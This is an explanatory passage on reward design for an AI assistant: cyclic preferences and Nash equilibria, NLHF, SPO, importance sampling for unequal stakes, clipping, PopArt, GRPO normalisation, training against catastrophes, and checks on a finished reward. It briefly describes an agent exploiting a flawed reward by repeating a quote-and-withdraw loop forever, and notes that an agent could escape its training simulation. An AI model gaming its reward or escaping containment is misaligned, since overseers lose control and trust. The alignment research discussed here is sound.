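Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the probabilities in the mixture. If some supplier earned more than 0 against it, a rival could beat the mixture by always choosing that supplier. If one of the three earned less than 0, the mixture would lose on average whenever it chose that supplier, and another would have to make up for it by earning more than 0. All three must therefore earn exactly 0:

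A: p(B) - 3p(C) = 0
B: -p(A) + 2p(C) = 0
C: 3p(A) - 2p(B) = 0

So p(B) is three times p(C), and p(A) is twice p(C). Since the probabilities sum to 1, the assistant should choose A one time in three, B one time in two and C one time in six. The probability of choosing each supplier is proportional to the margin between the other two.

If the overseer counts only wins, every margin is 1 and the equilibrium is to choose each action a third of the time. If margins are measured in dollars, this is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival that always chose B would gain (-1 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 33 cents per decision, against it. So the sizes of the differences matter within a single decision when preferences form a cycle, whereas they didn't affect which action was best when a utility function existed.

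### What the equilibrium guarantees

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every such game with finitely many actions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls this equilibrium the von Neumann winner and shows how existing algorithms for games can find it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls it a "maximal lottery", a term from voting theory.

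If one action beats every other, the equilibrium is to choose it every time, even when there are cycles among the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four answers. Three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so the equilibrium is to always choose the fourth.

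Christiano also points out that no alternative reliably outperforms an action in the mixture. For any alternative, the mixture includes an opponent against which the chosen action does at least as well. In the example, B does better than A against C, but against B, A earns $1 and B earns nothing.

The guarantee covers only averages over the mixture, so the assistant may still draw A, a supplier that loses to C by $3. The equilibrium also doesn't necessarily favour suppliers that do well on average. The assistant chooses A twice as often as C, even though A loses to its two rivals by an average of $1 and C beats its two rivals by an average of 50 cents. The assistant needs A because only A beats B, which it chooses half the time.

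Christiano thinks that if preferences come as comparisons, only the minimax equilibrium could be a sensible solution, but he doubts that it must be sensible. The argument for it is that for any other policy, the overseer's own judgments favour some alternative. This argument is weaker if the judgments are biased, because an overseer that favours confident wording will produce an equilibrium of confident answers. For most of the uses he has in mind, Christiano considers the equilibrium perfectly good, even if the overseer reports only which action is better.

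Random choice can also be a drawback. Two customers with the same complaint may get different replies, and the owner can't express a wish to treat customers alike through comparisons between single replies. A builder who wants a fixed choice could take the supplier whose worst defeat is smallest. That is B, which loses only to A, by $1. A player would choose the same way if they had to move first and their rival could see the move before responding. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bases a training method on this kind of sequential game.

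### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose the assistant always chooses B, and each round of training looks for the best reply to the current policy. The first round finds A, which beats B by $1. The best reply to A is C, which wins by $3, and the best reply to C is B, which wins by $2. Each new policy beats the one before, and the recorded improvements add up to $6, but after three rounds the assistant is choosing B again. As *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains, simple self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones, which is false when there are cycles.

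Smaller steps don't necessarily help, since the policy may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. But the average of all the policies during training can converge to it. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for a single agent playing against itself.

The main step of the argument is short. Let p[t] be the policy in round t. Playing against its own copy, it earns 0 on average, because C(a, b) = -C(b, a). Now use a learning algorithm which ensures that no fixed action would have earned more than ε per round above what the agent earned, against the same opponents. For every action a,

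(1/T) × sum over t of C(a, p[t]) ≤ ε

The left side is what *a* earns against the average policy, so no action beats that policy by more than ε. For standard algorithms, ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Swamy and colleagues also prove that it shrinks faster, roughly as 1/T, when one policy clearly beats all others. The method therefore need not be slow when there is no cycle.

Using the average policy means drawing one of the past policies at random for each decision. This is easy for three suppliers but hard for large networks, because the builder has to store every version. Regularisation avoids this storage by penalising the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before training, which pulls the policy inwards as it circles.

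### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use regularisation to make the current policy converge. They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a random person prefers y to y′. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, then repeats two steps. It mixes the current policy π[t] with the reference policy μ to form an opponent m[t], and raises the probability of answers that beat this opponent:

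log π[t+1](y) = (1 - ητ) log π[t](y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ m[t]) + constant

Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the penalty. The opponent's log-probabilities are the sum of the terms in π[t] and μ, apart from a constant. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy after T steps and the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The KL divergence is 0 when two policies are identical. At τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. Halving τ makes the penalised equilibrium a better approximation to the original one but quadruples the number of steps needed to reach the same bound. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each answer, not neural networks.

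An example with three types of people and three answers illustrates the benefit. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the shares of the types are 33%, 33.5% and 33.5%, a Bradley-Terry reward is highest for answer 1, so a policy trained on it without a penalty produces only that answer. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, the policy produces only answer 2. Between these two cases, the equilibrium probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 change only slightly, from 33.5%, 33.5% and 33% to 33%, 33% and 34%.

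These probabilities reflect how many people prefer an answer, not how much they care. If 51% of people slightly prefer one answer to every other and 49% find it harmful, the equilibrium without a penalty is still to give that answer every time.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising online posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. They varied the opponent from the current policy itself to the model before training. The table gives the win rates of some of the resulting models against a model trained in the usual way, on a learned reward:

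| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Wins against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 1 (always the starting model) | 14.8% |

The model with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison. Learning only to beat the starting model worked badly, although the resulting model beat it 94% of the time. The dip at 0.25 suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that their method is superior, since the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models, and they didn't tune the settings for each method.

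### Win rates as rewards

Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPO) is simpler. The agent produces several attempts, a judge compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a separate method, with a similar name, for finding the same equilibrium for language models. For the assistant, the builder could replace the share of wins with the average of C in dollars, which keeps the sizes of the differences.

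Swamy and colleagues first tried SPO on three options and three groups of simulated people, varying the group sizes so that the majority's preferences formed cycles. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly. Agents trained with a reward model typically ended up always choosing one option.

The next experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that could walk in any direction. The judge preferred positions up to 45 degrees further round the circle and, within that slice, positions further from the centre. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles with a radius of about 10. This matches the equilibrium on average, but at any one time the robot favoured one direction. The practical version of SPO keeps the policy that scores best on validation data instead of averaging all policies, so with cyclic preferences it may return a policy that another policy easily beats.

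On ordinary control tasks, where a true reward determined the preferences, SPO matched or improved on training with a reward model. With some preferences randomly reversed, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise. Builders therefore have a reason to keep a reward model if their contradictory preferences come mainly from careless judges. Comparing answers also takes more work than scoring them, since eight replies to one customer form 28 pairs.

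### How often majority cycles arise

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward function can rank every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In a simulation with three answers, which randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

Cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues show that with at least three labellers and n answers, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 - c₁e^(-c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds if all rankings are equally likely. It also holds if labellers tend to favour some answers, provided the weights for each answer's attractiveness stay within fixed limits.

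One answer can beat all the others even when some of those others form a cycle. Under the same assumptions, the probability that such a winner exists also tends to zero as the number of answers, n, grows, but more slowly. With three labellers it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of about ten.

These theorems assume randomly drawn rankings, and real people may agree more. *TASTE* (2026) tested this with designers who judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced a majority cycle in 21.1% of cases, and opposed factions should have produced even more. The observed rate was at or below 21.1% for all nine criteria and significantly below it for four. This suggests that the designers shared a weak order with individual noise, which a reward model can represent. Developers can run the same test on their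 own data before giving up on a utility function.

### Applications in 2026

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the equilibrium without changing the network. It samples N answers to a prompt, has a preference model compare each pair, and computes the equilibrium among those answers. For example, 16 drafts of an email make 120 pairs to compare. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the preference model's errors, and the method can't find a good answer it didn't sample.

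*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that a regularised algorithm converges to the equilibrium without averaging, at a speed that depends on how far the comparisons are from being differences between scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to image generators and adds a penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use the equilibrium to decide which agents are best for a given task. Their method, NashEval, estimates a separate equilibrium for each prompt or situation and corrects for comparisons missing from the data. They tested it on ten language models with 8,742 prompts, and on five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. Three judges, each with consistent preferences, supplied the comparisons.

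They measured exploitability, which is how far the best rival choice beats the method's choice, on a scale where 0 is a tie and 1 is a certain win:

| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Bradley-Terry with a similar correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One equilibrium for all situations | 0.423 | 0.105 |

The advantage is clear for the driving agents but small for the language models. An exploitability of 0.380 means that, excluding ties, the best rival would still win about 69% of comparisons. Ma and colleagues write that NashEval beat every other method head to head, but in their own language-model results, plain Bradley-Terry narrowly leads by 0.014. For the language models, using one equilibrium for all prompts was also less accurate than using Bradley-Terry scores that vary with the prompt, so accounting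 for the prompt mattered more than allowing for cycles.

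## Training on decisions whose stakes differ by orders of magnitude

A reward in dollars should be a million times larger when the assistant saves $10,000 than when it saves one cent. Neural networks learn badly from numbers that vary this much. Each parameter update is proportional to the reward, so if the step size is small enough for the $10,000 decision, the network learns almost nothing from a one-cent decision. If the step size is raised to suit one-cent decisions, a single $10,000 decision can undo much of what the network had learned.

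Christiano points out that a builder can ignore small decisions if large ones are about as common, because the small ones then account for almost none of the total value at stake. The builder can't ignore them when they are so much more common that they add up to a similar amount. Suppose that, across all the firms using the assistant, one million decisions have $0.01 at stake, one hundred have $100 and one has $10,000. Each class is worth $10,000 in total, so an assistant that neglected any of them could lose a third of the value.

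### Importance sampling

Christiano's remedy is importance sampling. The builder draws high-stakes decisions more often than they occur and scales their rewards down by the same factor. If p(x) is how often situation x really occurs and q(x) is how often the builder draws it, each reward gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and q cancels from the average:

sum over x of q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × R(x) = sum over x of p(x) × R(x)

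The average update therefore stays the same. If the builder draws the three classes equally often, q is 1/3 for each class:

| Stakes | True frequency | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0.9999 | 3 | 0.03 |
| $100 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| $10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

Every decision now has a reward of about 0.03, which an ordinary training algorithm can handle. Importance sampling leaves the average reward at 0.03 but reduces the mean square of the rewards from about 101 to 0.0009. The mean square largely determines the noise in the updates, so the builder needs roughly 110,000 times fewer draws for an equally accurate update.

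Drawing the payment too often also adds noise. If it made up 99.8% of the draws and the other two classes 0.1% each, the envelope decisions would need a weight of about 1,000, and their weighted reward would be 10. The mean square would rise to 0.2, more than 200 times its value under equal sampling. The noise is lowest when the builder draws each class in proportion to its total stakes, which here means equally often.

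### Clipping rewards

Early agents that learned Atari games clipped large rewards. The deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, limited every reward to between -1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for all games. This makes no difference in Pong, where no reward falls outside that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but the clipped reward is 1, the same as for a pellet. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that DQN therefore learned to score often rather than to score highly. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

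Clipping doesn't suit the assistant in the earlier example of unusual invoices, because clipping the dollar rewards would teach it to pay without querying, just as scoring every decision +1 or -1 did.

Training on the true, unclipped rewards doesn't always produce a higher score. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on the game Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the unclipped agent was maximising its score over too short a period.

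### Rescaling the value estimate

Van Hasselt and colleagues removed the need for clipping with a method called PopArt, which rescales the value estimate, the network's prediction of total future reward. Large values cause trouble in such a network because doubling them doubles both the errors and the weights in the last layer, which makes the updates to the lower layers four times as large. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values. The network predicts n, the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the mean:

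value estimate = σn + μ

A large reward changes μ and σ, which would change the estimate for every other situation too. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same time. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and n is 2, so the estimate is 2. If μ rises to 10 and σ to 100, the adjusted layer outputs n = -0.08, and the estimate is still 100 × (-0.08) + 10 = 2.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on a problem with rare, very large values. A small network had to output the value of binary numbers below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without rescaling, the network needed such a small step size that it hardly improved between the large examples. Rescaling without adjusting the last layer allowed a larger step size, but each large example then made the network's estimates for the small ones worse. PopArt avoided both problems.

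They then trained agents separately on 57 Atari games. With unclipped rewards, the typical size of an update varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Adding PopArt reduced this to less than two, and on 32 games the agents did at least as well as those trained with clipped rewards.

PopArt doesn't change which value estimates are correct, so a builder can safely use it to train a critic. But dividing the policy's rewards by σ as well can change the trade-offs. PopArt updates σ before using it, so even a huge value can be at most √((1 - β)/β) standard deviations from the mean, where β sets how quickly μ and σ adapt. If β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, so after a long run of one-cent decisions, the $10,000 decision would count about 100 times as much as each of them, instead of a million times.

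Giving each task its own μ and σ changes the trade-offs even more. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, did this when training one agent on all 57 games. They wanted every game to have a similar influence on training. The table shows the agents' median scores, where 100% is human performance:

| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
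| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Equal influence makes sense for games, whose points have no common unit. But if the builder treated envelopes and payments as separate tasks, PopArt would divide the payment rewards by about $10,000 and the envelope rewards by about one cent. The builder can avoid this by using PopArt only for the critic and converting the advantages back into dollars before they reach the policy. The policy's rewards then vary by a factor of a million again, which importance sampling can handle.

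PopArt also doesn't fix every problem of scale. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied all rewards in a simple game by 1,000. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, an actor-critic agent then scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. When Luo divided the rewards by 1,000, both versions scored close to zero. Each run used a single multiplier, so the experiment didn't test a mixture of large and small rewards.

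Some agents compress large values with a function similar to a square root. One of the learning rules Luo studied uses one that turns 100 into 9.15 and 10,000 into 109. The compression does no harm if the network uses it only internally and converts its predictions back to the original scale. If a builder used the compressed numbers as rewards, a sure loss of $100 would count about eight times as much as a 1% risk of losing $10,000, although the average loss is $100 in both cases.

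### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, after subtracting the group's mean reward, usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose half of the answers to an envelope decision earn $0.01 and the other half nothing. The mean and the standard deviation are both half a cent, so the advantages are +1 and -1. If half of the answers to the payment decision earn $10,000 and the other half nothing, the advantages are again +1 and -1. The division has removed the stakes. With the three classes at their true frequencies, their shares of the total reward become:

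| Method | $0.01 | $100 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, with or without importance sampling | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Clipping to between -1 and 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Dividing each decision by its own spread | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The division also cancels any importance weight, because that weight multiplies every reward in the group. A builder who can't switch the division off can still make training reflect the stakes by drawing each class in proportion to its total stakes and leaving out the weights. In the example, each class has a third of the total stakes, so it gets a third of the draws and a third of the influence.

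Most GRPO training uses rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards doesn't discard information about dollar stakes. It still changes how much each prompt counts, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 - p)). This is small for very easy and very hard prompts, so dividing by it gives them more weight. Murphy adds that dividing by a very small number can make training unstable.

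Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the exact effect. Each update raises the probability of the right answers relative to the wrong ones, and for a group of eight its strength is:

| Right answers | Standard deviation | Strength without division | Strength with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
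| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division narrows the gap between evenly split groups and 7-to-1 groups, but the table shows that the evenly split group still produces the stronger update, even though the single wrong answer in a 7-to-1 group gets a large advantage of -2.65. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, that the division makes nearly decided prompts count most and evenly split ones hardly at all.

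The division also changes what the training maximises. Without it, the objective is the average success rate p. Bay and Yearick show, citing earlier work, that with the division the objective for large groups becomes the average of 2 arcsin √p. Raising a prompt's success rate by one percentage point then counts 2.3 times as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%. They applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for a Llama model. For large groups, the division increased the share of the training signal that came from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

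That simulation is also an argument for the division. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each of the 6,000 prompts had its own single parameter, so learning one couldn't interfere with learning another. In a real network, relative weights matter because of such interference. The division also makes every update at least twice as strong, so unless the learning rates compensated for this, part of the gap may come from faster learning.

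In an actual training run, the effect was modest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the division multiplied rewards by an average of 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. Prompts differed more in how often they contributed at all, since GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. The hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, and easy ones to 5.26. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces such groups with new ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that leaving out these groups introduces a bias that the division rescales but doesn't remove. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, the remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of 17.6%, so their mean is too high a baseline.

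Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, a version that drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops a division by answer length, which had reduced the penalty per word for long wrong answers. In their experiments, wrong answers became much shorter while reasoning performance held up. Because they removed both divisions at once, the results don't show the effect of removing only the division by the standard deviation.

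A builder might reasonably divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards when they are 1 or 0, to put more weight on hard prompts, but should not do so when rewards are in dollars. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch is safer because it keeps the proportions within the batch. But without importance sampling, a rare batch containing the $10,000 decision would have a far larger standard deviation than the others, so that decision would still count for too little.

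### Estimating the stakes first

One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that importance sampling seems hard if the builder doesn't know in advance which decisions matter most. The reader wondered whether the builder could scale down a very large reward after noticing it and sample that decision more often from then on, but didn't yet see how to make this work.

One obstacle is that a reward measures only the difference between the two actions compared, while the stakes depend on all the actions available. Suppose the assistant pays at once 99.9% of the time, and the reference action is a second sample from the same policy. In 99.8% of comparisons both samples pay at once, so the reward is zero and the decision looks unimportant. The overseer would do better to estimate the stakes separately, by reviewing stored situations and judging the most that the choice could matter in each.

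These estimates can be rough. The weight depends on how often the builder actually draws a situation, so a wrong estimate leaves the average update correct and affects only the noise. Overestimates and underestimates add very different amounts of noise. If the overseer mistakes 100 one-cent decisions for $10,000 ones, the real $10,000 payment shares its third of the draws with them, and its weighted reward rises from 0.03 to 3. Training becomes noisier, but the mean square is still about 3,000 times lower than without importance sampling.

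If the overseer instead mistakes the payment for a one-cent decision, the builder will select it about once in three million draws, with a weighted reward of 30,000. Training will probably never include it, and if it does, the update will be enormous. The overseer should therefore overestimate the stakes when in doubt. Sorting messages by the sums they mention isn't enough, because a fraudster's message may contain only new bank details. If a filter removes such messages completely, reweighting can't make up for their absence.

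Even when the builder samples the right situation, a policy that almost never phones the supplier will rarely try the right action. Christiano suggests treating demonstrations as hints that help the agent find good actions without changing the reward. A few demonstrations of phoning the supplier could provide such hints here.

### Learning from very few cases

Importance sampling can't create new information. In the example, a third of all draws are the same payment decision, so the assistant may simply learn to phone that one supplier. Christiano accepts that rare decisions with very high stakes make learning hard, and thinks there are probably fundamental limits to how well anyone can do.

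Training on small decisions can help if the assistant can apply what it learns to large ones. Checking new bank details for a $40 invoice takes much the same skill as checking them for a $10,000 payment. But if fraudsters target only large payments, the assistant will learn from the small invoices that new bank details are harmless.

The builder can also simulate rare cases, which Christiano considers especially useful for avoiding obvious mistakes. A thousand invented messages with different suppliers and pretexts would stop the assistant from memorising a single one. The builder still needs to know how common real fraud is to set the weights. Suppose phoning costs $5 and a successful fraud costs $10,000. If one message in 10,000 is fraudulent, phoning prevents an average loss of $1 and isn't worth it, but if one in 1,000 is, phoning prevents an average loss of $10 and is. A tenfold error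 in the estimated frequency can therefore teach the assistant the wrong policy.

Average-case training gives little protection against such rare decisions. An assistant that always gets the $10,000 decision wrong loses a third of the total value, but 99% of samples of 10,000 decisions don't include that decision, so the assistant's average on them looks perfect. Outside the low-stakes setting, retraining after the mistake comes too late. Even an assistant trained perfectly on expected reward would accept a one-in-1,000 risk of losing $10,000 in return for a gain of $11. The owner might agree to that trade, but not if the loss would close the firm.

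### Learning to avoid catastrophes

For losses of this kind, *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a different objective, which is for the agent to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. During training, the builder can ask an oracle, such as a human reviewer, whether a record of the agent's observations and actions is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented records, so training can begin before the agent does any real work. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to consult the oracle.

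If the builder could ask the oracle an unlimited number of questions, the following procedure would work before each real task:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of -1 and start again.

The builder keeps training until no catastrophic run is left, so the reward of -1 doesn't have to reflect the size of the loss or how often it would occur. A competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a task involves 20 incoming emails and each could be any of 1,000 messages, there are 10^60 possible sequences.

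Christiano therefore suggests replacing the full search with an adversary, a second AI system that acts as the environment and earns a reward for causing a catastrophe. The adversary might write the fraudster's messages, for example. If N attempts fail, the agent goes on to its real task. He hopes the real world won't produce a catastrophe that the adversary couldn't. Christiano says this approach has serious problems and doesn't think it can work alone. A powerful agent's catastrophic actions may also look harmless to a human, so he wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

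One commenter questioned Christiano's assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. No such policy exists if the oracle judges only by results, because a bank holding the firm's money could collapse however carefully the assistant acts. The builder must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge whether the agent knew its actions would cause harm. The commenter also doubted that explicit training against catastrophes is necessary, since an agent that reliably accepts human correction might know enough to avoid them.

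*Online Learning 2* sets out conditions under which an agent can learn, in a separate training phase, to avoid catastrophes, and acknowledges that they are hard to meet. The learner needs an at least partly correct hypothesis about where catastrophes occur, and the builder may not know which situations the agent will face. Failures during training must also be harmless, which they are not if the agent can escape from its training simulation. The assistant can therefore practise on fraudulent invoices only if nothing in the simulated office connects to a real bank account.

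## Testing the finished reward

A builder can find many faults in a reward by examining its values before training an agent. A reviewer can start with checks that only require asking the overseer more questions, and finish with one that needs records of past decisions. As before, J(a, b) is the overseer's raw judgment of how much better action a is than action b.

| Check | What to compute | What a failure looks like |
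|---|---|---|
| Swap the actions | J(a, b) + J(b, a) | The sum is far from zero, or the sign doesn't flip |
| Go round a loop | The sum of the rewards for actions that leave the firm where it began | The sum is higher than the firm's actual gain |
| Look for cycles | The share of sampled triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | The same cycles return when the builder asks again |
| Change the yardstick | The sign of each comparison in dollars, in minutes and in a basket of both | High-stakes choices reverse |
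| Add up the stakes | Each stake class's share of the total reward that reaches the policy | The share is far from the class's share of the value at stake |
| Look back | Old forecasts of differences and the outcomes that followed | The forecasts are wrong on average, or the large ones mostly come out smaller |

In an invented example, an assistant's overseer is a language model that compares actions in dollars. The builder has the model judge 500 pairs in both orders. The sign flips in 492 of them, and the other eight pairs differ by less than a cent, so the overseer passes. This check needs the raw judgments, because averaging the two orders makes C(a, b) = -C(b, a) true by construction. It doesn't detect a preference for long or confident answers.

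The reward fails the loop check. Asking a supplier for a quote and then withdrawing the request leaves the firm where it began, except that each step costs 10 cents in clerical work. The builder rewards the assistant for the change in the overseer's forecast, minus these costs. When the assistant asks for the quote, the overseer values the new position at $4.00 more than the original one. When the assistant withdraws the request, the overseer makes a new forecast that values that position at only $2.50 more than the original. The rewards are $3.90 and -$2.60, so each loop adds $1.30, and an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards would repeat the loop forever. The builder fixes this by storing one forecast for each position and using it for both steps. If the stored figure is $4.00, the reward for withdrawing is -$4.10, and the loop adds up to the true loss of 20 cents.

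Of 300 sampled triples, 9 are cycles. Random answers would produce about 75, since two of the eight possible sets of three answers are cycles. When the builder asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, only one cycle remains, so most of the nine were noise. Changing the yardstick reverses 4 of 1,000 choices, none worth more than 30 cents.

The reward also fails the stakes check. As in the earlier example, decisions with $0.01, $100 and $10,000 at stake each account for a third of the total value. The builder draws the three classes equally often and gives them the right importance weights, but one-cent decisions still supply 99.99% of the reward that reaches the policy. This happens because the training code divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the stakes, before it applies the weights. The weights then make the advantages for the $10,000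 payment a million times smaller than those for the one-cent envelopes. Removing either the division or the weights restores each class to a third. The overseer's rewards were correct, so the builder could find this fault only by looking at the numbers that multiply the gradient.

For the last check, the firm sees the outcome of only one action per decision, so the builder assigns each of 400 small orders to one of two suppliers by coin toss. The overseer forecast that orders sent to its preferred supplier would turn out $1.20 better on average. They turn out $1.10 better, with a standard error of 15 cents, so the overseer passes for small orders. Nobody would decide a $10,000 payment by coin toss, so for payments that large the builder has only a few past cases to check against.

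After the repairs, the builder should repeat the checks on new cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, the judge agreed with human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

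The builder may end up with two candidate rewards, perhaps one from an expensive overseer and one from a cheap one. Comparing them by training an agent on each is slow, and the agents' behavior can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

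Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), measures how far apart two rewards are without training anything. It ignores the scale of the whole reward and any potential-based shaping, since neither changes which policies are optimal. It has three steps:

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) - R(s, A, S′) - γR(S, A, S′) ], where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions.
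2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a broad range of cases.
3. Take √((1 - ρ)/2) as the distance, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers both the reward for leaving situation s and the average that step 1 subtracts by Φ(s), so Φ(s) cancels. Φ(s′) cancels in a similar way. For single decisions, γ is 0, so step 1 only subtracts the average reward in each situation.

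Suppose the assistant has to answer a complaint and deal with a suspicious payment, and the builder has three candidate rewards. The arrows show what step 1 does to each (invented) number:

| Action | Dollars, compared with doing nothing | Half-dollars, compared with the worse action | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reply | 31 → +1 | 4 → +2 | 1 → +0.5 |
| Brief reply | 29 → -1 | 0 → -2 | 0 → -0.5 |
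| Phone the supplier | 10 → +10 | 40 → +20 | 1 → +0.5 |
| Pay at once | -10 → -10 | 0 → -20 | 0 → -0.5 |

Before step 1, the correlation between the first two rewards is -0.12, which makes them look unrelated. After step 1, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, because the rewards differ only in their reference action and unit. The correlation between the first and third rewards is 11/√202 = 0.77, so their distance is 0.34. These two rewards favour the same actions, but the third gives the reply as much weight as the payment. EPIC therefore detects rescaling that changes trade-offs between decisions.

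However, the distance can hide errors in small decisions because it is based on a correlation, which depends on squared rewards. In the example with three stake classes, the single $10,000 decision accounts for about 99% of the squared rewards. A reward that got every one-cent decision backwards would lose a third of the total value, yet its distance from the correct reward would be only 0.001. The builder should therefore compute the distance separately for each class.

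Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, provided that the test cases cover what the trained agent will do. They built a reward called Mirage to show what can happen when the test cases don't. In a maze, Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a larger reward than the real goal did. The distance was 0.017 when the test cases came from random movements and 0.00005 when they came from an expert, since neither went near the spot often. With a mixture of expert and random movements, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored -30.4, compared with -5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. A builder who tests the assistant's reward only on ordinary days, without any fraudulent messages, could miss a serious flaw in the same way.

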